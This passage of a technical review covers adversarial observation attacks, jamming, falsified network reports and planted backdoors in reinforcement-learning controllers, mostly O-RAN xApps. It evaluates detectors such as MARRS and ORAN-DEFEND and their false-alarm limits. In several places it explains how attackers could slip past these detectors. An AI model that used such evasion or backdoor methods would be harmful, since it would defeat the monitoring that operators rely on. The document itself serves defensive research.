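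The leading detector at the time, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), mostly failed this test. It predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, then scores the prediction error at each step separately. At a single step, a correlated error looks much like an independent one. PEDM's average AUROC was 0.51 when the observation consisted only of noise, 0.59 when noise affected the observations of a control task, and 0.57 when noise affected the task's true state.

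The paper's own detector, DEXTER, computes hundreds of statistics over windows of ten steps for each input. It then uses isolation forests, which score a case by how few random splits of the data separate it from the rest. In 2025, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, cut the hundreds of statistics to two: the average of the window, and how closely its last value resembles the others. The table gives the range of AUROC over three noise levels and both kinds of correlation:

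| Environment | Noise affects | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Observation | 0.51–0.62 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.84–0.96 |
| Acrobot | Observation | 0.50–0.57 | 0.71–0.99 | No test |
| Reacher | Observation | 0.50–0.87 | 0.60–0.97 | 0.77–0.87 |
| Cartpole | True state | 0.56–0.66 | 0.73–0.88 | 0.77–0.87 |
| Reacher | True state | 0.50–0.55 | 0.51–0.70 | 0.70–0.87 |

DEXTER used the same window length and 1% false-positive target in every environment, so its results are a fair test of whether the same settings work across environments. Detection ranged from near-perfect to no better than chance. An alarm rule built on DEXTER took an average of 8 steps to detect strong noise in Acrobot, but 197 steps to detect one kind of medium noise in Reacher, where episodes last about 200 steps.

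DEXTER also did worse than PEDM on older tests with severe, sudden changes. When a strong extra force pushed the cart in Cartpole, PEDM scored 1.00 and raised an alarm almost immediately, while DEXTER scored 0.56 and raised no alarm before the episode ended. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors.

DEEDEE gave steadier results and took about 2 seconds to train, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. But which of its two statistics was useful depended on the task. The resemblance score alone reached 0.92 for one kind of correlated noise in Cartpole but only 0.51 for minor action noise in Reacher. Aljaafari and colleagues also tuned one setting on 100 validation episodes. If those episodes contained anomalies, a defender with only clean runs could not tune it the same way. The researchers call for tests in more varied environments to see how far the method generalizes.

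### OOD-RL-Bench and matched-time comparison

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026, compares more kinds of detector under one protocol, but only in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. Using one trained agent, they fitted eight detectors to 30 clean runs of up to 500 steps, then tested them on 20 runs for each of nine anomalies, which always began at step 166. The table gives averages over the nine anomalies. Runs without an alarm are assigned a delay of 334 steps, the longest possible.

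| Detector | What raises its score | AUROC | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | The next observation is far from even the closest prediction | 0.874 | 272 |
| Time-series features | Unusual statistics over a short window | 0.839 | 49 |
| Density estimate | Few clean observations are similar | 0.730 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several prediction models disagree | 0.720 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | High reconstruction error | 0.705 | 130 |
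| Mahalanobis distance | The observation is far from the clean average | 0.649 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Similar stretches of flight drift apart quickly | 0.539 | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | Small deviations add up over time | 0.495 | 146 |

PEDM came first here, although it had been close to chance on correlated noise. This again suggests that a ranking from one benchmark may not hold on another.

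These AUROC figures come from a matched-time comparison, which compares a detector's scores in a run with an anomaly to its scores at the same steps of a clean run started from the same random seed. Comparing scores from before and after the anomaly begins can mislead, because a detector's score may rise as the craft nears the ground even if nothing is wrong. Suppose the score is normally 2 at step 100 and 5 at step 300, and a fault that begins between those steps does not affect it. The rise from 2 to 5 would look like a successful detection, but a matched-time comparison would show no difference, because the clean run also scores 5 at step 300.

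Lyapunov divergence mostly detected that time had passed. Its raw AUROC of 0.901 would have made it look like one of the best detectors, but it still reached 0.812 when Mittag and colleagues scored clean runs as if an anomaly had begun at step 166. Under the matched-time comparison, its AUROC fell to 0.539, while PEDM's fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

The same flaw may affect the older results of Danesh and Fern and of Nasvytis and colleagues, because both compare steps from before and after the anomaly in the same run. The effect is probably small in a steady task such as balancing a pole, but could be larger in LunarLander, one of Danesh and Fern's environments. The flaw also matters for transfer, because a trend that helps a detector in one environment may be missing in another.

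Performance varied even more by anomaly than by detector. The next table lists the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC for each anomaly. The false positive rate uses a threshold that catches 95% of anomalous steps, and the delay uses the threshold set on clean runs.

| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | False positive rate | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise in the readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
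| Readings randomly set to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Sudden shift and wider spread of all readings | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 84.6% | 323 |
| Engine control that sticks | Density estimate | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45 |
| Larger movements at every step | PEDM | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297 |
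| Larger movements only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334 |
| Movements that gradually become larger | PEDM | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326 |

Crude corruption of the readings was very easy to detect. A delayed observation is harder to detect because every value is a genuine reading from a few steps earlier and looks normal by itself. Larger movements that depend on the action are harder still, and PEDM never flagged them.

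The long delays show that a detector with a high AUROC can still raise the alarm too late to be useful. PEDM's threshold was its highest score on any held-out clean step. This keeps false alarms rare, but most anomalous scores stay below the threshold until late in the run. For larger movements at every step, time-series features had a slightly lower AUROC than PEDM, at 0.899, but raised the alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM.

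### From faults to attacks

None of the nine anomalies is tailored to the agent. Nobody chose the noise to push the lander towards a wrong action, or kept it small to avoid an alarm. A detector's success on these faults is therefore weak evidence that it would detect attacks.

A detector that catches random noise may miss an attack, partly because noise has to be far larger to do the same harm, and larger changes are usually easier to detect. In OOD-RL-Bench, the detector PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 when movements were 120% larger than normal, but only 0.608 when they were 15% larger. An attacker can also choose the direction of the change. A detector may respond quite differently to two perturbations of equal size, and an attacker who knows how it works will look for one it misses.

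Five of the anomalies, including the noise and the delay, also omit the agent's reaction, because Mittag and colleagues added them to recordings of normal flights in which the lander acted on the true readings. A real observation attack does harm by changing the agent's actions, and the resulting odd behaviour might give a detector more evidence. Danesh and Fern, and Nasvytis and colleagues, fed the corrupted readings to the agent during the run, which is closer to an attack in this respect.

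A detector's failure on a fault is more informative about how it will handle attacks than its success is. An attacker who controls the link between sensor and agent can delay observations, so a detector that misses a delay caused by a fault will also miss the same delay used as an attack. The worst attack available is at least as hard to detect. Similarly, a detector that misses correlated noise may miss a perturbation that stays the same from step to step. Nasvytis and colleagues warn that such detectors could leave a system open to Franzmeyer and colleagues' illusory attacks.

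False alarm rates depend only on clean runs, so they carry over from a fault benchmark to an attack benchmark if the detector, threshold, agent and environment stay the same. For example, a predictor that raises an alarm on 10% of clean steps in the fault benchmark will do the same in the attack benchmark.

These benchmarks also provide indirect evidence about moving a fitted detector to a new environment unchanged. Danesh and Fern treat altered gravity as an anomaly, but for a defender looking for attacks, the altered environment may just be where the agent now operates. Gravity rose by at most 7% in their simulated robots, yet the detectors often distinguished altered physics of this general kind from normal operation. A fitted attack detector of the same type would probably raise extra false alarms after such a move. Detectors that are more sensitive to unfamiliar conditions are likely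 to transfer worse.

### What ties a detector to its environment

Detectors that use a dynamics model are the most closely tied to the environment they were trained in. Visual Foresight learns how one game's screen changes, and PEDM learns how one machine responds to its controls. Such a model may not accept input from a new environment, since a network trained on LunarLander's 8-number observations cannot process Hopper's 11-number ones. If the format does match, the model will still apply the old environment's physics and make prediction errors even when no attacker is present.

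A detector with a statistical guarantee still depends on the environment it was built for. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) trains an autoencoder on an environment's transitions and uses conformal prediction to guarantee a detection rate. Conformal prediction sets the detection threshold by ranking the autoencoder's errors on held-out data, so the guarantee holds only if that data resembles what the detector will encounter. In a new environment, the defender would have to retrain the autoencoder and collect new data to set the threshold.

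Action statistics depend on both the game and the agent. AD³'s table for a game with four actions has no entries for a fifth. Even if two games have the same number of actions, a pair of actions that is common in one may be rare in the other. Retraining the agent can also change which pairs are common within a single game.

A detector's threshold depends on how much its score varies in normal operation, which differs between environments. Thresholds still look like the easiest part to replace, because setting a new one requires only clean runs. Time windows also tie a detector to its environment, though less obviously, because the same number of steps can cover less than a second for one agent and many minutes for another.

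Detectors that examine only the policy's response are tied to the environment in fewer ways. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's curvature test uses no model of the game and learns only the mean and standard deviation of one score from a clean run. It is therefore a good candidate for the missing experiment, which is to test a detector unchanged in a new environment. A researcher could take the threshold from one game and apply it to the agents for the others. Their seven games would give 42 ordered pairs, and scoring the clean and attacked observations would require no new attacks. The false positive rate on clean play should be measured first, because the share of attacks caught means little if the old threshold also flags half of all normal frames.

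## How have the observations of network-management agents been attacked, and what has detected it?

Researchers have attacked learning controllers in mobile networks and built detectors for false measurements, but rarely in the same study. Most papers that attack a reinforcement learning agent test no detector, and most of the detectors protect other kinds of program or look for a different threat. The data come from simulators, emulators and laboratory testbeds, not from an operator's live network.

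### What a network controller does and observes

A base station divides its radio capacity into small blocks of frequency and time, and a resource-allocation controller decides which users get which blocks. A traffic-steering controller decides which cell (roughly, which base station) serves each phone, and when to hand the phone over to another cell. A slicing controller divides the capacity between classes of service, usually fast data such as video (eMBB), large numbers of simple devices such as sensors (mMTC), and traffic that can't tolerate delays or errors (URLLC). These jobs suit reinforcement learning because each decision affects how congested the network is at the next one.

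A network-management agent observes a short list of key performance indicators (KPIs), such as data rates, signal strength and error rates. The slicing agent in *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) observes seven numbers: the number of free blocks, and the priority of each of three slices and whether it has a request. The agent in *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) observes eight KPIs over the last 20 time steps, or 160 numbers. Raw KPIs are on different scales, including megabits per second, decibels and index values, unlike the pixels of an Atari screen.

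Most of this research concerns O-RAN (open radio access network), an architecture that splits the base station into parts from different vendors and adds controllers that run third-party software. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two such controllers. The near-real-time controller runs programs called xApps, whose control loops take between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. The slower controller runs rApps, which plan over periods longer than a second and can send policies to the xApps.

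Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing O-RAN Security*, and Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025), in *Rogue Cell*, trace how a measurement reaches an xApp:

1. Each phone measures the signal strength of nearby cells and reports it to the cell that serves it.
2. The cell combines these reports with its own KPIs and sends them to the near-real-time controller.
3. A monitoring xApp writes them to a shared database.
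4. Other xApps read the database, make their decisions and send commands back to the network.

### Where a false report can enter

An attacker can interfere at every stage of this path:

- Near the phones, an attacker can transmit over the reference signals that the phones measure. Public standards fix when and where those signals appear. Fake or compromised phones can also send false requests for capacity.
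- Whoever runs a cell can report false KPIs for it. Aizikovich and colleagues point out that operators increasingly share sites and networks, and that payments can depend on how many users each operator serves.
- Between the cell and the controller, an attacker who intercepts the connection can alter reports in transit.
- Inside the controller, a malicious xApp can change entries in the shared database. Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025), in *KPI Poisoning*, describe an earlier study that did this to an xApp for classifying radio interference. An attacker who has taken over the victim xApp can alter its inputs directly.

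Encryption and secure hardware can protect the link and the xApp. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that these measures do not protect against jamming, because jamming makes the phone measure the wrong value before the measurement is encrypted. The same measures would not stop a dishonest cell, because it sends false figures over its own legitimate connection.

### What the attacks did to the controllers

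In *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (2024), Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues attacked a reinforcement learning agent trained with PPO to allocate blocks to 40 users of four base stations. The training data came from 89 hours of experiments on Colosseum, a large radio-network emulator. Their white-box attack, "policy infiltration", uses a form of the iterated gradient method with ε = 0.01 and stops once the agent's output changes.

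| Measure | No attack | FGSM | Policy infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data rate, eMBB (Mbps) | 3.39 | 3.01 | 2.36 |
| Data rate, mMTC (Mbps) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Data rate, URLLC (Mbps) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Successful block allocations | 52,511 | 40,834 | 9,473 |
| Packet delivery rate | 82.58% | 82.01% | 22.26% |

The abstract gives the loss in packet delivery as 77.74%, which is 100% minus the 22.26% delivery rate under attack. Measured from the clean rate of 82.58%, the loss is 60 percentage points, or 73%. The 40% drop in the URLLC data rate is only approximate, because it is based on figures with one significant digit.

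FGSM barely changed the delivery rate at this bound, which is enough to ruin a Pong agent's score. But the iterated attack shows that a controller that reads measurements can still be vulnerable. Ergu and colleagues tested no detector. They have jammers and compromised phones in mind, but their algorithm alters the agent's input values directly. They also computed the reward from the altered observations, so the fall in average reward from 55.22 to 9.96 may partly reflect false readings rather than worse service.

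Balakrishnan and colleagues, at Intel, compared direct changes to the input with jamming. They attacked a traffic-steering xApp, a DQN-based reinforcement learning agent, in a simulated network of six cells and 50 users. They measured the coverage rate, which is the data rate that all but the worst-served 5% of users exceed. Without an attack, the agent's coverage rate was 54% higher than with a simple rule that connects each phone to the strongest signal.

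Changing each input feature by about 6% of its range cut the agent's coverage rate by 48%, to 0.16 gigabits per second, which is less than the 0.2 the simple rule achieves without the agent. Jamming did less damage, and the largest drop it caused was about 25%. A jamming signal about eight times as strong as the receiver's own noise lowered the coverage rate by 13%, or by about 10% if the attacker had to use a substitute model. An attacker who could reach only 10 of the 50 phones, but with a stronger signal, lowered the coverage rate by 15%.

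The attack crowds users into a few cells. This hurts the worst-served users but leaves the network's total capacity almost unchanged, so an operator watching only the total would not notice it. Balakrishnan and colleagues used robust training, which improved coverage under jamming by about 15%, but did not test a detector.

Tests on radio equipment are rarer. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) attacked an interference-classification xApp on a prototype LTE/5G testbed and a power-saving rApp on a commercial emulator. The attacker only needs to monitor the data the apps use, and the attack could succeed even against adversarially trained models. However, the interference xApp is a classifier, not a reinforcement learning agent.

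### Slow recovery after jamming

Tashman and Cherkaoui measured how often each slice missed its agreed service level. Their controller, a double DQN agent in a simulated cell, keeps learning while it operates. The attacker jams transmissions, and the failures lower the agent's reward. The researchers assume that the attacker can't access the seven numbers the agent observes, because the base station keeps them internally. The attack therefore targets the reward rather than the observations, and a detector that checks only those seven numbers would have little to find.

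The base station had 11 blocks per time slot, and the attacker could jam five. The eMBB slice needs five blocks, URLLC three and mMTC one. The attacker learned to jam URLLC and mMTC together and mostly spare eMBB, and the two jammed slices then missed their service levels at high and nearly equal rates. All three slices need only nine blocks in total, so the agent could have served every request at once. Much of the damage probably came from the failed transmissions rather than from bad decisions by the agent.

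When the jamming stopped, eMBB recovered quickly, while URLLC and mMTC took longer. The agent's average reward eventually returned to the level of an agent that had never been attacked. Part of the delay comes from the measure, which covers the previous 20 time slots and so still counts failures from before the jamming ended. Tashman and Cherkaoui also attribute the delay to stricter service targets, but that can't explain mMTC's slow recovery, because its 80% target is the lowest of the three. A simpler explanation is that the attacker had concentrated on URLLC and mMTC.

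The recovery depends on continued learning, which is also how the attack alters the policy. A fixed policy would return to normal as soon as its inputs did. If the alarm comes late, an agent that learns during deployment also needs time to relearn.

### MARRS and the dishonest cell

The most detailed detection study is by Aizikovich and colleagues, who built both an attack and a detector. They connected a network simulator with six cells and 50 moving users to the O-RAN community's controller software. One xApp looks for users with poor service, a second predicts the quality each user would get in each neighbouring cell, and a third decides whether to move the user. The predictor is a statistical forecasting model, so the attacked controller is not a reinforcement learning agent, although many other traffic-steering systems use one.

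To attract more users, the malicious cell's operator trains a copy of the predictor, then searches for small changes to the cell's own KPIs that push the forecast into a better quality category. The search uses HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only a model's outputs. The cell's average number of users rose from 4.27 to 10.61, about 2.5 times as many. (The paper describes this as 248.5% greater, but the increase is 148.5%.) When two cells used the attack at the same time, the average for one non-malicious neighbour fell from 14.34 users to 7.23.

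The detector, MARRS, relies on the fact that cells in one network affect each other. It works as follows:

1. For each cell, it collects 11 features, including throughput, the number of users, how many arrived and left, and the average and spread of their signal quality. It standardises the features and cuts them into time windows.
2. For each cell, an autoencoder trained on clean windows turns each new window into a short code. It uses long short-term memory (LSTM), a kind of recurrent network.
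3. MARRS joins each cell's code to the average code of all the other cells: zᵢ = [eᵢ, (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ eⱼ], where eᵢ is the code of cell i, n is the number of cells and the sum leaves out cell i.
4. A second autoencoder for each cell learns to rebuild the cell's original features from zᵢ.
5. If the error of this second reconstruction reaches a threshold, MARRS marks the cell's report as untrusted.

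A report may therefore look normal by itself but be hard to reconstruct, because it doesn't fit the reports from the rest of the network.

Aizikovich and colleagues trained MARRS on 10,531 clean records and compared it with three simpler detectors, including a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the clean data. The last column below is derived from the other three and does not appear in the paper.

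| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.837 | 0.522 | 1.000 | 20% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.871 | 0.578 | 0.985 | 15% |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.873 | 0.793 | 1.000 | 25% |
| MARRS | 0.992 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 1% |

MARRS detected every attacked window and, by this calculation, raised a false alarm on about one clean window in a hundred. Its F1 score was 0.978. A variant that judges several consecutive windows together, by majority or unanimous vote, raised precision to 1 but lowered recall somewhat.

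It is unclear how much of this performance comes from the network-wide context. The figures for MARRS imply that about 18% of the test windows were malicious, while those for the plain autoencoder imply nearly half, although the paper describes a single test set. The paper also reports an accuracy of 0.917, a precision of 0.932 and a recall of 1 for a version of MARRS without the other cells' reports. These can't all be correct, because if no attacks were missed, the accuracy and precision would require more malicious windows than there were windows in total.

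MARRS may also be detecting the result of the attack more than the false report. One of its features is the number of users in the cell. In the single-attacker test, the malicious cell had 1 to 7 users in the clean run and 7 to 14 under attack, so counting users alone would have separated the two almost perfectly. An alarm that depends on this count would come only after the cell had taken the extra users. Aizikovich and colleagues could have checked this by scoring the first false reports, before any users had moved.

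The MARRS evaluation also used the threshold that gave the best F1 score, and finding that threshold requires examples of attacks. The attacker did not try to avoid MARRS. A dishonest operator who knew about MARRS could report a smaller improvement, or raise several features together so that they remained consistent.

### Other detectors for false KPIs

Alimohammadi and colleagues trained an LSTM network to recognise forged reports, using labelled examples of real and forged ones. They ran a commercial O-RAN emulator for three hours with 50 users and three base stations, recording six KPIs per user every second. To forge a user's reports, they estimated the mean and covariance of that user's KPIs, multiplied both by 1.2 to 1.5, and drew random values from the resulting distribution.

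The detector caught between 62% and 99% of the forgeries. Detection improved with larger exaggerations and longer sequences of reports. The forged values were random draws, so they probably lacked the continuity of real reports from one second to the next, which would help explain why longer sequences helped. A forger who multiplied the real values by 1.2 would preserve that continuity and might be much harder to catch.

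Each check took 40 to 50 milliseconds. This fits most near-real-time control loops but not the fastest, which repeat every 10 milliseconds.

Alimohammadi and colleagues did not connect a controller to the forged data, so the study measures detection but not damage. They judged the likely harm from what each controller does, and rated it highest for traffic steering and energy saving. For example, a false report of low demand might cause an energy-saving controller to switch off cells that people are using.

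A 2024 study by Groen and colleagues comes closer to testing a detector on an attacked agent. According to Alimohammadi and colleagues, the attacker altered the KPI reports of a slicing xApp trained by reinforcement learning, and the defence used autoencoders. But the alterations were random noise, so the study doesn't show how well an autoencoder would work against a gradient-based attack such as policy infiltration.

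### Hidden triggers in purchased controllers

Two studies from 2026 address backdoors planted during training. An operator may acquire one by buying a trained xApp from a dishonest vendor. The backdoor's trigger appears in the KPIs, so it reaches the policy the same way as any other false report.

Uddin and colleagues planted backdoors in a reinforcement learning agent (DQN) with two actions, one normal and one harmful. They used KPI recordings from the Colosseum emulator. Their detector, ORAN-DEFEND, uses principal component analysis to find the 20 directions in which clean KPI windows vary most. The score is the part of an observation s that those directions can't describe:

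ρ(s) = ‖(I − UUᵀ)(s − μ)‖₂,

where μ is the average clean observation, I is the identity matrix and the columns of U are the 20 directions. The threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores on clean data. ORAN-DEFEND also removes this leftover part from every observation before the policy sees it, so the defender needs no access to the policy's internals.

The detector's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00 for four ways of planting the backdoor when the triggers lay entirely outside the 20 directions. Removing the part of the observation outside those directions restored all of the lost return. The test's design nearly guaranteed these results, because Uddin and colleagues had deleted every part of the trigger that the detector can't detect.

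They then tested the full triggers, which lower the reported data rates and raise the error rates, much as a poor connection would. Three of the four triggers had between 36% and 67% of their length outside the 20 directions. Detection fell to an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.62, and the defence recovered at most 22% of the lost return. For at least one backdoor, attacked observations scored lower on average than clean ones. The fourth trigger had 98.5% of its length outside the 20 directions, and the defence removed it completely.

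The observations still contained the information needed to detect the other three triggers. A small neural network that used ratios between KPIs and checks of physical consistency reached an AUROC of 1.00 on all four, although it was trained on labelled examples of the triggers. An autoencoder trained only on clean windows recovered at least 94% of the lost return when the policy acted on its reconstructions. Linear methods miss some of the dependencies between KPIs, which favours non-linear detectors for this kind of input.

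The results also depended on keeping triggers out of the clean data. When 10% of the windows used to find the 20 directions contained a full trigger, recovery for the easiest of the four backdoors fell from 99.9% to zero, because the detector had learned the trigger as normal variation.

Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, look for the backdoor before the controller goes into service. Their method tries sequences of actions that an attacker could take in a simulator, and uses tree search to concentrate on those that most reduce the agent's reward. The agents had learned by reinforcement learning, and the mobile-network tests used a simulator in which the agent assigns users to cells and sets transmission power. The table gives the share of searches that found a working trigger within 1,000 episodes:

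| How readily the trigger works | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse (2023) | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always | 0.936 | 0.949 | 0.013 |
| Sometimes | 0.906 | 0.484 | 0.020 |
| Rarely | 0.735 | 0.121 | 0.015 |

The new method's advantage is greatest for the stealthiest backdoors. It found no triggers in clean agents. During operation, it compares an attacker's actions with the triggers it has found and, if they match, uses the simulator to choose a safer action. This took about 26 milliseconds and restored the average data rate to within about 5% of a clean agent's.

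The search might also find weaknesses left by ordinary training, since it looks only for inputs that lead to poor results. But Chen and colleagues did not test it on observation attacks, and it can't detect a false report that differs from every trigger it found in advance.

### Misleading an agent by acting on the network

Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) developed FARLAND, a framework for training reinforcement learning agents to protect simulated or emulated computer networks. They consider it unrealistic for an attacker to change such an agent's observations directly. The observations come from logs and traffic records, which encryption can protect, and an attacker able to rewrite those records would already have so much access that they would be unlikely to start by fooling the agent.

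Molina-Markham and colleagues expect attackers to manipulate observations indirectly, by doing things on the network that leave the desired traces. The attacker first works out which observation ô would mislead the agent most, then finds the actions x that are most likely to produce it by estimating the probability distribution p(x | ô). The researchers propose doing this with probabilistic programming, which can use a model of the network to infer an observation's likely causes.

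In their simpler demonstration, a defending agent monitors a network of ten computers through counts of events such as file transfers, web requests and failed logins. It can isolate a computer or move it to a decoy network. Some versions of the agent learned to lure the attacker into the decoy when the attacker used only known techniques to steal a file. When the attacker mixed in actions that resemble ordinary use, the agent failed to learn a suitable policy, and the attacker stole the real file most of the time. This attack took place during training, and the study did not include a detector.

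Indirect manipulation is not strictly an observation attack, because it changes the true state. The file transfers really happened, so the log entries are accurate, and a detector that looks for mismatches between records and events would not flag them. Detecting the manipulation would mean identifying events that somebody caused in order to mislead the agent, which probably requires information about what ordinary users do.

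Attackers can either act on a mobile network or make the reports about it false. A fake phone that requests capacity acts on the network, which records the request accurately. A jammer that distorts only the reference signals makes phones report conditions that don't exist on the data channels. The dishonest cell of 2025 both falsifies and encrypts its own reports, so the argument that encryption makes direct manipulation of reports unrealistic doesn't apply to it.

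## What stands between a benchmark result and a live network?

Attacks are much more common in benchmarks than an operator would expect on a live network. Lin and colleagues attacked half of all steps, and the scores for MARRS imply that about 18% of its test windows were malicious. When attacks are rarer, a detector with the same detection and false-positive rates produces a larger share of false alarms.

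### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a controller makes one decision every 100 milliseconds, or 864,000 a day, and an attacker alters one observation in 10,000. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would raise about 78 true alarms and 8,640 false ones a day, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

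The 1% false positive rate in this example is realistic for current detectors. Uddin and colleagues set ORAN-DEFEND's threshold to allow about 1% false alarms, and the implied rate for MARRS is similar. If a detector raises no alarm on n independent clean observations, its false positive rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.009% therefore takes about 33,000 clean observations with no alarms, which is twice the size of the whole dataset that Uddin and colleagues used (16,482 observations).

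Some operators would want even fewer false alarms. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) cites the view that one false alarm every six months can be too many for an industrial plant. For the controller in the example, that rate would be one false alarm in 158 million decisions.

An operator can reduce false alarms by responding only when several alarms occur close together, for example when at least five of the last ten observations raise one. If errors are independent and occur at the rates above, clean observations would trigger this rule about once in seven weeks, and the rule would catch more than 99.9% of attacks that cover ten observations in a row. But false alarms on a network probably cluster, because traffic from a stadium crowd that looks abnormal now will still look abnormal a second later. The rule would also miss an attacker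 who alters single observations far apart.

Benchmarks can also favour the wrong threshold. Koistinen and colleagues tested their detector on recordings from a small working water-treatment plant, which include 41 staged attacks. With the threshold that gave the best F1 score, it detected 15 attacks at a false positive rate of 0.4%. They then changed the rule to respond only to sudden rises in the anomaly score, and set the threshold on clean data. The detector now found 20 attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but its F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.03. The F1 score counts every unflagged moment of an attack as a miss, even though one alarm per attack may be all an operator needs. An attacker could evade the new rule by raising the anomaly score slowly.

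### What counts as a small change to a KPI?

Most benchmarks limit the attacker with a single perturbation bound for all inputs, which can be too strict for one KPI and too loose for another. For example, 4G phones originally reported signal strength in whole decibels from −140 to −44. A bound of 0.01 of that range is 0.96 decibels, less than one reporting step, so an attacker limited to valid reports could not change the value. For a data rate that varies between 0 and 100 megabits per second, the same bound allows a change of 1 megabit per second, which may be much smaller than the ordinary variation.

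Rescaling does not solve the problem. Uddin and colleagues scale each KPI to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The bound then depends on how much each KPI varied in the recordings, so an attacker may make larger changes to a KPI if it was recorded in a busy week rather than a quiet one.

KPIs also depend on each other. When the signal gets worse, the base station normally switches to a more robust way of encoding data, which lowers the data rate. A report that combines a very poor signal with a record data rate is suspicious even if each value is normal by itself.

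A more realistic bound would restrict the attacker to the KPIs they can reach and the values the reporting format allows. For each of those KPIs i, it would also limit the size of the change and how fast the reported value can move:

|ŝᵢ(t) − sᵢ(t)| ≤ εᵢ and |ŝᵢ(t) − ŝᵢ(t − 1)| ≤ rᵢ,

where s is the true value, ŝ is the reported one, and εᵢ and rᵢ are in the KPI's own units. A final condition would require the reported KPIs to be consistent with each other, for instance by limiting the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on clean reports.

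The attack on an energy controller in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* shows why it matters to limit how fast readings can change. With a carefully chosen bound, the attack did significant damage even though the altered readings as a group did not differ significantly from the originals. But the changes from one reading to the next had a clearly different distribution, so an evaluation that ignores those changes would allow attacks that a simple check could detect.

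The limits should also depend on the attacker. A jammer has limited transmission power and can't set each KPI separately. A cell that sends false reports can give any value for its own KPIs, so only the other cells' reports limit which values are plausible.

### Clean data and drifting thresholds

Nobody can certify that a live network was free of attack while a detector was learning what is normal. Uddin and colleagues suggest running the controller in a closed test cell first. They found that a clean sample of 8 worked as well as one of 2,048 against triggers that lay entirely outside normal variation. But a test cell lacks the crowds, neighbouring cells and interference of a real network, so an operator has to choose between test data that may not be representative and live data that may contain an attack. Triggers in 10% of the supposedly clean data were enough to make ORAN-DEFEND useless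 against one backdoor.

Even a good clean sample goes out of date. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) lists users' movements, changing demand, special events and new infrastructure as causes of drift, a change in the data after training. Drift may affect only some cells, so the learned relationships between cells can become outdated while the network as a whole looks stable. This is a particular concern for MARRS, which checks each cell's report against the others'.

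A small drift in clean scores can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and 1% of them exceed the threshold. If a software release raises the average score by one standard deviation, about 9% will exceed the threshold, or 80,000 a day for the controller in the example. The same shift has a larger relative effect with a stricter threshold, raising a false positive rate of 0.009% more than thirtyfold, to 0.3%.

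The water-treatment recordings show drift in a real system. Koistinen and colleagues trained their detector on data from 2015 with a target false positive rate of 0.1%. On clean data from 2017, the rate was about 1%, or three to four false alarms an hour, repeatedly caused by the same few sensors. Recalibrating the threshold with the 2017 data kept the false positive rate on target for recordings from 2019, but the detector no longer detected attacks well. Retraining the whole detector on the 2017 data did not fix this. The 2019 sensor data contained only 11 attacks, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but the result shows that a detector can keep a stable false positive rate after it has stopped detecting attacks well.

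The threshold in that study comes from conformal prediction, which turns a score into a false alarm probability by comparing it with n earlier clean scores:

p = (1 + number of earlier scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

If the detector raises an alarm whenever p ≤ α, its false positive rate is at most α. This holds for any distribution of scores, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new clean scores would not change their joint probability. Drift breaks this assumption. The method also needs at least 1/α − 1 earlier scores, or about 11,100 for a rate of 0.009%. A controller that decides every 100 milliseconds would collect these in under 19 minutes, but scores collected at night would be a poor guide to scores at rush hour.

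Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, deal with drift by giving each earlier score a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. The false positive rate is then at most

α + Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ),

where dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution changes when the new score trades places with earlier score i. Without drift, every dᵢ is zero and the original guarantee returns. The method learns the weights as it runs, and can give more weight to scores from similar conditions, such as the same phase of a repeating cycle. On seven collections of recorded signals, with one of the forecasting models tested, it lowered the average false positive rate from 11.1% with a fixed conformal threshold to 7.7%. These rates are for the threshold that gave the best F1 score, and are still far too high for the controller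 in the example.

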